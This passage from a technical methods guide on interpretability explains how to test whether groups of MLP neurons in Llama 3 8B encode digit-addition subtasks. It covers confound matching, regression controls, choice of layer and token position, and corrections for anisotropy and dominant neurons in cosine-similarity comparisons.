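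Another option is to write one of the two numbers differently. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared neurons' responses to numbers written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). The average correlation between responses in the two formats was 0.59 to 0.70 for number-selective neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but randomly chosen neurons in the same models also reached 0.30 to 0.51. In Qwen models, the correlation for number-selective neurons ranged from 0.01 to 0.64.

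For addition, a researcher could pair "154 + 635 =" with "one hundred thirty-seven plus six hundred eleven equals". The random baseline pairs must also mix the two formats, because changing the format lowers the similarity of every pair. If the pairs that share the subtask are still more similar than the random pairs, shared digit tokens can't be the cause. If they no longer are, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may add differently when it reads numbers as words.

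Baeumel and colleagues began every addition prompt with the same solved example, 157 + 431 = 588. A fixed template like this makes all pairs more similar, including random ones, so it can't by itself create a gap in similarity between pairs that share the subtask and random pairs. It can make the gap smaller, because the unchanging part of the activations makes up a larger share of each vector.

The example also contains the subtasks 1+4 in the hundreds place, 5+3 in the tens and 7+1 in the units. When a prompt repeats one of them, the model has already seen the result and might copy it instead of calculating it. It is safest to leave these subtasks out or to use several different examples. With several examples, the researcher can also require the two prompts in every pair, same-subtask or random, to begin with different examples. Each subtask should appear equally often with each example.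 If 1+6 mostly followed one example and 2+6 another, neurons responding to the example could produce a gap in similarity between same-subtask and random pairs.

### Regression on measured confounds

Matching becomes difficult when there are many confounds, or when it is impossible to write inputs that agree in one and differ in another. The alternative is to keep all the pairs, measure the confounds for each and estimate their effects together. For the hundreds subtask, a regression could take the form

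s_ij = β₀ + β₁T_ij + β₂R_ij + β₃D_ij + β₄O_ij + ε_ij

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity of the activations for prompts i and j. T_ij is 1 if the prompts share the hundreds subtask, R_ij is 1 if their answers have the same hundreds digit, and both are 0 otherwise. D_ij is the difference in size between the answers, O_ij is the number of matching digits in the other two columns, and ε_ij is the error term. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much more similar the activations are for pairs that share the subtask than for pairs that don't but have the same values of R, D and O.

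Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* to test whether language models use separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks in these four domains, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the model's performance, then measured how much these sets overlapped. Averaged over six models, the overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

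Tasks from the same domain also tend to use similar words and templates. Physical reasoning tasks mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. To check whether this similarity explained the result, Han and colleagues took all 1,035 pairs of tasks and used regression to predict each pair's neuron overlap from whether the tasks shared a domain and how similar their prompts were in meaning. They tested the effect of domain by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times and repeating the regression each time.

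Four regressions predicted the overlap between two tasks from whether they shared a domain and how similar their prompts were, each using a different measure of prompt similarity. With a measure based on shared words (TF-IDF), pairs from the same domain had an overlap 0.38 standard deviations higher than pairs from different domains with equally similar prompts. The difference was 0.47 with averaged word vectors (GloVe) and 0.42 with the vectors that one of the models assigns to its input tokens, but only 0.14 with SBERT, a model trained to match human judgments of how similar sentences are. All four differences were statistically significant.

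The domain therefore appears to matter beyond the wording of the prompts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure of wording. A regression removes only the part of a confound that the chosen measure captures, so the estimated effect of the subtask or domain can still include the rest. Including several measures in the same regression would be a stricter test than using each separately.

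β₁ can also be misleading if similarity does not change linearly with D_ij. Suppose the hundreds neurons respond only to size, with a similarity of 0.8 when two answers are less than 50 apart and 0.5 otherwise. A straight line through all the pairs would predict too little similarity for answers that are close together. Same-hundreds pairs nearly always have close answers, so β₁ could come out positive even though the neurons do not encode the subtask. A researcher can reduce this risk by replacing D_ij with categories, such as 0–24, 25–49 and 50–99, each with its own coefficient.

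*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading an uncorrected similarity score can be. A common method of comparing two networks checks whether inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. By this method, two image-recognition networks scrambled with random noise scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on related images scored only 0.95. The scrambled networks scored so high because inputs that resembled each other as images also had similar representations in both networks.

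To correct for this, Cui and colleagues measured how similar the inputs were and used regression to subtract the part of the internal similarity that this predicted. The score fell to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which put the two comparisons in the expected order. The correction assumes that the two kinds of similarity are linearly related. Allowing for curved relationships hardly changed the fit, apart from a slight improvement in deeper layers. They checked this on images, so a study of addition would have to repeat the check with its own prompts.

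Han and colleagues also used a control that does not require measuring the confound. They ran their analysis on GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but failed nearly all the reasoning tasks. With the same prompts, the overlap within domains was only 2.7 times the overlap between domains, compared with more than four times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6.

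A researcher could give the addition prompts to a model that can't add. The template, shared digits and operand sizes would be unchanged, so an equally large gap in similarity between the chosen pairs and random pairs would count against the subtask as the explanation. This control doesn't rule out the size of the answer, because a model that can't add may not represent the answer.

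## Choosing the layer, the token position and the vector

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and each produces activations at every token of the prompt. The model can add 1 and 6 only at a layer and token position where it has information about both digits. If a researcher records activations where the model lacks either digit, even well-matched pairs reveal nothing about the subtask.

### When the operands reach the last token

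Llama 3 8B produces its answer at the equals sign, the last token of the prompt, so attention has to bring the operands there. To find the layer where this happens, Baeumel and colleagues swapped the outputs of individual blocks between prompts.

1. Take two prompts with the same first operand and second operands that differ in every digit, such as 347+231 = 578 and 347+512 = 859.
2. Run the model on 347+512 and store what each attention block and each MLP block adds to the residual stream at the last token.
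3. Run the model on 347+231, but replace the output of one block with the stored one. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Record how much the probability of 859 rises and how much that of 578 falls.
5. Repeat this for every block and average over many pairs of prompts.

If attention brings in the second operand in layer 15, swapping the attention output of layer 5 changes almost nothing, because that output is nearly the same for both prompts. Swapping the output of layer 15 replaces 231 with 512, so the later layers add 347 and 512.

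Baeumel and colleagues found this jump in layer 15 when the second operand varied and in layer 16 when the first one did. In the larger Llama 3 70B, it came in layer 39 of 80 for both operands, and in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it came in layer 17 of 32. In Gemma 2 9B, it did not come until layer 28 of 42. Neither the layer number nor the relative depth carries over between models, so researchers have to repeat the search for each new model.

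The approach comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, who worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They combined the two changes in probability into one number, the indirect effect of a block:

IE = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

Here r is the answer to the prompt that supplied the stored output, and r′ is the answer to the other prompt. P is a probability without the swap, and P\* is the same probability with it. If the swap raises the probability of r from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of r′ from 0.90 to 0.60, the indirect effect is ½ (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. Relative changes can be huge when P(r) is close to zero, but Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with differences in log probability.

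At the last token of GPT-J, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20 had large effects. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that have different operands but the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. The attention blocks still had about the same effect, but the effect of the MLP blocks dropped sharply. This suggests that attention brings in information about the operands and that these MLP blocks add information about the result. The same control in Llama 3 8B could identify the layers where a similarity gap is most likely to come from the result digit.

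Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, identified layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B by a different method. They replaced the residual stream at each token with its average over prompts that have the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. At the equals sign, this average contains no information about the operands of any particular prompt. On sums of three numbers, the model stayed accurate when they replaced layers 0 to 14 together, but its accuracy collapsed when they included layer 15. After layer 14, attention from the last token to the other tokens was needed only in layers 15 and 16.

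They also identified which attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) read each number. The head that read the first number was in layer 16, and those that read the second and third were in layer 15. Baeumel and colleagues found the same order for two numbers.

The order matters for the published similarities, which start at layer 15. The MLP block in that layer runs after the layer's attention block, so it receives information about the second operand but may receive little or none about the first. A similarity gap in layer 15 could therefore reflect only the second digit of a subtask such as 1+6. The units neuron that responds to a second operand ending in 2 is in this layer.

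A researcher can test whether the first operand arrives late by using pairs that share only that operand's digit. If it does, their gap should be close to zero in layer 15 and clearly positive from layer 16 onwards. The published gaps grow between layers 15 and 17 at all three digit positions, which is consistent with late arrival, but the falling baseline could also explain the growth.

A model that is bad at arithmetic may not have a clear arrival layer. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel and colleagues found that attention passes on the inputs and MLP blocks combine them in models that are good at arithmetic, but that weaker models lack this division of labour. In Pythia 2.8B, a small model, the middle and late MLP blocks had a strong effect at the last token only after Stolfo and colleagues trained it on sums and other problems with three numbers. It is therefore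 safest to measure the gap in every layer of a control model that can't add.

### Where to stop

The arrival of the operands determines the first candidate layer, but the last needs a separate criterion. Baeumel and colleagues stopped at layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, based on the size of the neuron groups and how well a classifier could identify the pair of digits from the selected neurons alone. The classifier did well in layers 15 to 24 and worse after that.

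Mamidanna and colleagues give another reason to treat the layers after 24 differently. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream of earlier layers, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. From around layer 24, the correct answer was usually among the top three candidates. Neurons in later layers therefore receive a residual stream that already contains the answer, so a gap there may reflect the number the model is about to write.

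Baeumel and colleagues replaced activations in layers 15 to 24 with those from another prompt. To test the upper limit of this range, they extended it to layer 28. This made no significant difference, and they concluded that late MLP layers are less responsible for the digits of the result. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because layers 25 to 28 compute their activations from a residual stream that the earlier replacements have already altered. Those activations may already resemble the other prompt's, so replacing them would change little even if they were important. Replacing only the activations in layers 25 to 28 would be a better test.

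### Earlier layers as a negative control

The layers before attention brings operand information to the last position serve as a negative control. With a fixed template, every prompt has the same token at that position, so the activations there should be almost identical for all prompts in these layers. Same-subtask pairs and random pairs should both have a similarity close to 1, and the gap between them should be close to 0.

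Baeumel and colleagues report no similarities for layers 0 to 14, although recording them would take little extra work because the model computes these layers anyway. In layer 15, the average similarity of random pairs is already only 0.70 to 0.73. If it fell to this level from nearly 1 in layer 14, the timing of the drop would support the claim that the differences come from the operands.

A clear gap in an early layer, such as layer 5, would need an explanation. The cause may be a simple mistake, such as recording the activations at the second operand instead of the equals sign. This happens easily when software pads shorter prompts to a common length, which shifts the position of the last real token. The prompts might also differ in more than their operands, for instance if some subtasks appear more often with one solved example than with another. A researcher should choose neurons in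 the early layers by the same procedure as in the later ones, so that the check also detects gaps created by the choice of neurons.

Some information about the operands may also arrive early. Mamidanna and colleagues showed that the model can do without this early transfer, but not that it never happens. Their reduced version of Llama 3 8B, with averages up to layer 14 and restricted attention afterwards, correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solved, but only 85% of the two-number sums. The other 15% may depend on information that arrives before layer 15 or on other connections that the researchers removed.

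Because the baseline limits the gap, a gap close to zero is weaker evidence in the early layers. If random pairs have an average similarity of 0.99, the largest possible gap is 0.01, so a gap of 0.005 is half the maximum. The two averages should therefore appear next to the gap for these layers too.

### The token position

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "347 + 231 =", the activations at 347 and at the plus sign can't depend on 231, so a gap measured there can come only from the first operand. At 231 the model has both numbers and could in principle start adding.

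However, Llama 3 8B doesn't seem to need to combine the numbers before the last token. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked every token except the last from attending to the other numbers, and the model solved three-number sums as well as before. Activations at 231 would largely reflect that number anyway. The equals sign is therefore the natural place to measure the gap for all three digit positions in Llama 3 8B.

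The same position is misleading for Gemma 2 9B, which only has to produce the first digit of the answer at the equals sign. Baeumel and colleagues looked for its neuron groups there and found none for the units digit. The hundreds group persisted to the final layer, while the tens group was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank drastically.

Gemma 2 9B may have neurons for adding units even though the units group is missing. At the equals sign, the model doesn't need the units digit yet, but it may need the tens column to determine whether to carry a 1 into the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the short-lived tens group serves this purpose. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that the models it examined rely on a one-digit lookahead when adding several numbers, regardless of the models' size or how they split numbers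 into tokens.

To test for a units group in Gemma 2 9B, a researcher would have to extend the prompt to "347 + 231 = 57" and record the activations at the final 7, where the model has to produce the 8. This changes the negative control, because the last token is now the tens digit of the answer, which varies between prompts. Similarity in early layers will therefore be well below 1 for many pairs. In sums without carries, however, the tens digit of the answer is unrelated to the units subtask, so random pairs end in the same token about as often as same-subtask pairs do. The gap between the two groups in early layers should still be close to zero.

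### Neuron activations, MLP output or residual stream

Having settled on a layer and a position, a researcher still has three vectors to choose from.

| Vector | Entries in Llama 3 8B | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations | 14,336 | The activation of each neuron in one layer, before the last matrix of the MLP block |
| MLP output | 4,096 | The sum that all neurons of that layer add to the residual stream |
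| Residual stream | 4,096 | The encoding of the token plus everything that the layers have added so far |

The residual stream is the least suitable vector for finding where the model handles a subtask. Each layer adds to it, so a similarity gap in layer 20 may come from what layer 16 added. The MLP output belongs to a single layer, but it mixes the contributions of all neurons in that layer, so it can't show whether one group handles the units and another the hundreds.

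Selecting some of the 4,096 entries of the MLP output, as one selects neurons, would not get around this, because the entries depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would produce exactly the same output, but each entry would be a mixture of the old ones.

Cosine similarity over all entries is unaffected by this. A rotation Q changes neither the lengths of two vectors nor the angle between them, so

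cos(Qa, Qb) = cos(a, b)

Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their cosine similarity over all entries, but it can change the similarity over a subset of them. For example, the vectors a = (3, 1) and b = (3, −1) have a cosine of 8/10 = 0.8. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.41, 2.83) and (2.83, 1.41), whose cosine is still 0.8. If we use only the second entry, the cosine is −1 before the rotation, because 1 and −1 have opposite signs, and +1 afterwards, because both entries are positive.

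Neurons don't have this problem, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry of the hidden layer separately. Rotating the hidden layer would change what the block computes, so researchers say that the layer has a privileged basis. This makes a subset of neurons well defined, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single clear function.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* provides evidence that the choice of vector matters. The study used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "have" and not "has". It ranked the entries of each vector by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranking ones, set the rest to their average, and measured how much of the preference remained. Preserving the preference took about a hundredth as many entries with neuron activations as with MLP outputs. With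 a better method of estimating the effects, about 200 neurons were enough to match the full model almost completely. Neuron activations also had a large advantage over MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The choice of vector also affected which layers seemed important. The highest-ranking entries of the MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-ranking neurons were spread more evenly across the model. These results concern grammar and effects on the output, so they don't prove that neuron activations are best for similarity tests on addition. But a test that compares groups of neurons needs small sets of entries that have an identifiable function, and such sets were easier to find among the neurons in this study.

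The wording of the paper by Baeumel and colleagues leaves some doubt about which vector they measured, and its neuron numbers add to it. The paper identifies five neurons by number, all below 4,096, although the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B are numbered up to 14,335. If the numbers were spread evenly over that range, the probability that all five would fall below 4,096 would be (4,096/14,336)⁵, or about 0.2%.

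Five hand-picked examples raise the possibility that the groups consist of entries of the MLP output, but they are not enough to confirm it. If so, the groups would not be groups of neurons, and the similarities would partly depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. Anyone replicating the experiment can check this in the researchers' published code before choosing a vector.

### Reporting every candidate layer

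Reporting only the layer with the largest gap exaggerates the result. Suppose the true gap is zero in ten layers and each estimate has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of the ten estimates would average about 0.015. Errors in neighbouring layers are not independent, which makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't remove it. A significance test therefore has to account for the number of layers.

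A single layer can also be unrepresentative. In the results of Baeumel and colleagues, the hundreds neurons have the largest gap of the three groups in every layer from 15 to 23, but in layer 24 the units neurons do, with 0.24 against 0.21 for the hundreds. Someone who saw only layer 24 would conclude that the units neurons, rather than the hundreds neurons, respond most consistently to their subtask.

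It is better to fix the range of layers with the swapping procedure before computing any similarities, then report both averages and the gap for every layer in that range. The same table or graph should include the early layers so that readers can see whether the gap appears when the operands arrive. Researchers who need a single layer for further experiments can choose it on one half of the prompts and measure the gap on the other half.

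## Why unrelated inputs look alike, and how to correct for it

A neuron that has the same large value for every input makes unrelated inputs look alike. For example, the activation vectors (10, 1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, but without the common 10 their cosine is 0.

The first neuron in this example is both constant and much larger than the others, but a group can have either property without the other. A common mean makes all pairs more similar, even when no neuron is much larger than the others. If 1,000 neurons each average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, random pairs have a similarity of about 0.8. A large neuron that varies determines which pairs are similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0, 0) and (−10, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine of −0.98, although the inputs agree in three of the four neurons.

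### Splitting the activation vector into three parts

The activation vector x for an input with subtask c is the sum of three parts:

x = m + s_c + r

Here m is the mean over all inputs, s_c is the mean for subtask c minus m, and r is the remainder. By definition, s_c averages zero over the dataset and r averages zero within each subtask.

As in the formula for the expected gap, only the parts that two inputs share contribute to their average dot product. It is ‖m‖² for random pairs and ‖m‖² + S for same-subtask pairs, where S is the average of ‖s_c‖². The average squared length of a vector is ‖m‖² + S + R, where R is the average of ‖r‖². If all vectors have the same length L, dividing by L² turns the dot products into cosines:

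- random-pair similarity = ‖m‖² / L²
- same-subtask similarity = (‖m‖² + S) / L²
- gap = S / L²
- corrected similarity = gap / (1 − random-pair similarity) = S / (S + R)

Random-pair similarity is therefore the fraction of the activations' squared length that comes from their common mean, and the gap between same-subtask and random pairs is the fraction that comes from the subtask. The corrected similarity removes the mean and measures how much of the remaining variation between inputs comes from the subtask. It is 0 if the subtask has no effect on the activations and 1 if the subtask accounts for all the variation.

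Applied to the units neurons of Baeumel and colleagues, the formulas give these shares:

| Layer | Common mean | Subtask (gap) | Remainder | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 21 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Between layers 15 and 24, same-subtask similarity falls and the gap between same-subtask and random pairs doubles, but the corrected similarity falls only slightly, from 0.12/0.28 = 0.43 to 0.24/0.66 = 0.36. The gap grows mainly because the common mean shrinks.

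The three measures rank the layers differently. Of the ten layers, layer 20 has the third-highest same-subtask similarity, the third-smallest gap and the seventh-highest corrected similarity. But most differences in corrected similarity are too small to interpret. The published averages are rounded to two decimals, and with rounding alone, layer 15's corrected similarity could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.46.

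The corrected similarity of the hundreds neurons stays between 0.51 and 0.57 from layer 15 to layer 23, then drops to 0.30 in layer 24. The gap doesn't show this drop, since it is larger in layer 24 (0.21) than in layer 15 (0.17). The correction also removes the gap's peak at layer 22, where the corrected similarity is 0.54, slightly below its value in layer 15. Numerical size may account for much of these values.

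All the prompts use the same template and solved example, so only the six operand digits differ. If the units neurons ignored the tens and hundreds columns, prompts with the same units subtask would activate them identically, and the corrected similarity would be 1. It is 0.43, so more than half of the variation in these neurons depends on digits in the other two columns. The group may still be more sensitive to the units than other groups are.

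### When the formulas fail

The formulas hold exactly if we scale every vector to length 1 before computing the three parts. We need to assume equal lengths only when we interpret the shares as properties of the original activations. For example, inputs that activate the whole group ten times as strongly as others dominate the mean of the original vectors, but cosine similarity counts all inputs equally.

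One check is the mean-norm ratio, which *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports next to random-pair similarity. It is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. If all the vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio equals the random-pair similarity, so a similarity of 0.72 should come with a ratio of about 0.85. A clear mismatch means that the lengths differ too much to treat the squared ratio as the random-pair similarity.

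The formulas also assume that the remainders of two paired inputs are unrelated. If same-subtask pairs share a solved example more often than random pairs do, their remainders are similar too, and the gap includes this similarity. A confound that always accompanies the subtask is part of s_c. No correction of the cosine can separate that confound from the subtask, so matched pairs are still necessary.

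Excluding same-subtask pairs from the random pairs matters more when there are few subtasks. With K equally common subtasks, it multiplies the expected gap in similarity between same-subtask and random pairs by K/(K − 1). The gap hardly changes with 55 subtasks, but it doubles in a test that only distinguishes odd from even answers, where K = 2.

Dividing by one minus the baseline magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in the gap becomes 0.036 when the baseline is 0.72 and 1 when it is 0.99. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to questions that mix two languages. It compares models using corrected values but plots uncorrected values for individual layers, because the correction can exaggerate differences in early layers with a baseline close to 1. The correction is meant for comparing layers, neuron groups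 or models with different baselines. Within one layer, it doesn't change which of two kinds of pairs is more similar.

### Anisotropy and its causes

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity of random pairs. In 2019, Ethayarajh found it in every context-sensitive layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was almost 1.

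*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) repeated the measurement with 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The average was 0.89 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.98 in the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another language model. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single vector regardless of context, averaged only 0.13 and 0.10.

Newer models also have high averages. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages from 0.86 to 0.99 for six representative models, including 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

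These figures concern the vectors that pass from layer to layer, not the neurons inside MLP blocks. Neurons can have a large common mean simply because some models use a nonlinear function that never produces negative values, so the terms of the dot product can't cancel out. If every neuron took a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others and of the input, two activation vectors would still have a cosine of about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. In gated blocks such as those of Llama 3 8B, activations can be negative, so this explanation doesn't apply directly.

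Researchers don't agree on what causes anisotropy in general. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports that earlier researchers attributed it to the way models learn to predict tokens. In this explanation, training keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction, and the other vectors drift with them. Subtracting the mean then removes nearly all the anisotropy.

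Godey and colleagues tested this explanation on models where rare tokens should matter less. Models that read characters or bytes were also anisotropic, some of them more so than ordinary language models. In the speech models they tested, random pairs had an average similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Even an untrained transformer block produced outputs that were slightly more similar to one another than its inputs were. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of such a block, attention became more concentrated on a few positions. They suggest that training favours this concentration and so produces a common direction.

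Their results do show that rare tokens can't be the only cause. The claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers is harder to defend, because of the vision transformers they tested, MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had low similarities in all layers. Holmström and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that attributes anisotropy to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. If that is right, anisotropy comes at least partly from the training method.

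Average cosine similarity is also disputed as a measure of isotropy. Rudman and colleagues argued in 2022, as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports, that isotropy properly means that variance is spread evenly over all dimensions. Average cosine similarity instead reacts to shifts of the mean. Holmström and colleagues found that random pairs had an average similarity of 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. But in the layer they examined for each model, two directions captured 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477. A high baseline therefore can't be used to tell whether the remaining variation comes from a few dimensions or from thousands.

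### How a few neurons can determine the gap

Subtracting the random-pair similarity removes the effect of the common mean, but it doesn't change how much each neuron counts. Let V_i be the variance of neuron i across inputs and ρ_i the share of that variance that the subtask explains. Then S is the sum of V_i ρ_i, S + R is the sum of V_i, and

corrected similarity = Σ V_i ρ_i / Σ V_i

The corrected similarity is an average over neurons, weighted by their variance, so a neuron with 30 times the standard deviation of another counts 900 times as much. The share ρ_i equals F/(1 + F), where F is the neuron's Fisher score.

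Suppose a group has 100 neurons, all with a mean of zero. Ninety-nine have a standard deviation of 1, and the subtask explains half the variance of each. The last neuron has a standard deviation of 30 and doesn't respond to the subtask. The corrected similarity is 49.5/999, or about 0.05, even though nearly every neuron responds to the subtask. If instead only the last neuron responds, with half its variance explained, the corrected similarity is 450/999, or about 0.45. The random-pair similarity is zero in both cases, so subtracting it doesn't change either result.

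Timkey and van Schijndel found this kind of dominance in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They split each cosine into the contributions of individual dimensions, a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and averaged these over random pairs. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of 768 dimensions contributed about 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed 99% or more.

To test whether these dimensions also determined which pairs were similar, the researchers removed them and recomputed the similarities. When they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. In the last layer of XLNet, the figure was 2.8%. In both models, the pairs that had seemed most similar were similar mostly in a single dimension.

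Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. So a similarity gap that comes mainly from a few neurons with large activations may have little to do with how the model produces its answer.

The table published by Baeumel and colleagues limits how far one neuron can dominate their groups. With vectors scaled to length 1, the variance of the similarity between random pairs is at least as large as V_i² for any neuron i. A neuron's share of the total variance therefore can't exceed

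standard deviation of random-pair similarity / (1 − random-pair similarity)

For the hundreds neurons in layer 24, this limit is 0.27/0.69, or 39%, the highest value in the table. For the units neurons it never exceeds 29%. So no single neuron can explain most of the variation in any group, although a few together could. The limit doesn't apply to the common mean, which could come from one neuron.

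### Massive activations

The most extreme values are called massive activations. These are residual stream entries 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as typical values, according to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). They can stay almost constant across inputs and act like a fixed term that steers attention towards particular tokens.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these very large activations to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalisation step and MLP block in that layer greatly amplify the first token's vector, and the residual stream carries the result into later layers. The direction of this vector hardly depends on the input. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the activations to an earlier point, the MLP block of the first layer, in the Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models tested.

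*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single entry of the vector entering one MLP block controls whether massive activations appear. When that entry is extreme enough, the block's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of its last matrix, and those columns already have the shape of massive activations. Some explanations depend on the gated design of such blocks, but *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found similar spikes in blocks without gates. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) connects massive activations to a model's resistance to small changes in its input, but notes that the reasons for these activations are not yet well understood.

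Massive activations are not an obvious explanation for the baseline of 0.72 in the units neurons. They occur mostly at the first token, while the experiment looks at the last token. They also occur in the residual stream, which the model normalises before each MLP block, so, as *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) points out, the scale of the residual stream doesn't reflect the scale of activations inside the block.

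Neurons can also have extreme values. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them only in a few early and late layers, at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. They are therefore unlikely in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, but an equals sign might count as a token with little meaning, so a researcher should check the largest activations there.

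Comparing activations at the wrong token position could hide a real effect. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors with few large entries. An MLP block that receives almost the same vector for every input produces almost the same neuron activations, so all pairs would have similarity close to 1.

### Comparing the remedies

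| Remedy | Effect on the common mean | Effect on dominant neurons | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the random-pair similarity | Removes it from the average | None | The overall level of similarity |
| Subtract each neuron's mean | Removes it | None if they vary | Each neuron's average activation |
| Standardise each neuron | Removes it | Gives all neurons equal variance | Differences in how much neurons vary |
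| Use rank correlation | Leaves much of it | Limits their influence | The size of differences between activations |
| Drop dominant neurons | Removes only their part | Removes them | Everything those neurons encode |

Subtracting each neuron's mean activation before computing the cosine brings the random-pair similarity close to zero. If the resulting vectors have similar lengths, the similarity of same-subtask pairs is then close to the corrected similarity. The mean should come from the same dataset as the pairs, because a mean over general text would not remove what all addition prompts have in common.

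The mean should also come from many inputs. Averaging only the two vectors at the start of this section gives (10, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting this mean leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0), which have a cosine of −1 instead of 0. With 1,000 prompts, the cosine shifts by only about −0.001.

Some software offers Pearson correlation as an alternative to cosine similarity. Applied to two activation vectors, it subtracts each vector's average across neurons rather than each neuron's average across inputs, so a neuron that is highly active on every input can still make unrelated inputs look alike. For example, the correlation between (10, 1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 1, 0) is still 0.99.

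Standardising means subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. All neurons then have the same variance, and the corrected similarity becomes roughly the plain average of their shares ρ_i. Standardising also removes the effect of each neuron's scale, which is arbitrary in a gated MLP block. We can double a neuron's activation by doubling the weights for the factor that bypasses the nonlinear function, and halve the neuron's fixed vector to compensate. The model's output stays the same, but without standardising, the neuron counts four times as much in the dot product.

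The disadvantage is that neurons which barely vary count as much as those that vary a lot. A neuron that ranges from 0.001 to 0.002 may add almost nothing to the residual stream, and one that never varies would require dividing by zero. One solution is to subtract the mean and then multiply each neuron's activation by the length of its fixed vector. Neurons then count according to how much they change the residual stream, and the arbitrary scaling cancels out, but a few neurons can dominate again.

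Rank correlation replaces each vector's activations with their ranks before correlating them. An activation of 10,000 then counts no more than one that barely exceeds the rest. But a neuron that always has the largest activation still ranks first for every input, so random pairs remain similar. The rank correlation is 0.5 for the two example vectors. A random-pair baseline is still necessary unless the researcher standardises the neurons before ranking them.

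Dropping dominant neurons is easy, but the number to drop is arbitrary, and the dropped neurons may be the ones that encode the subtask. Researchers should report the gap for several cut-offs, as Timkey and van Schijndel did when they removed one, three and five dimensions. A related method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and removes the directions in which the vectors vary most. These directions usually mix many neurons, so the method is less suitable for comparing neuron groups.

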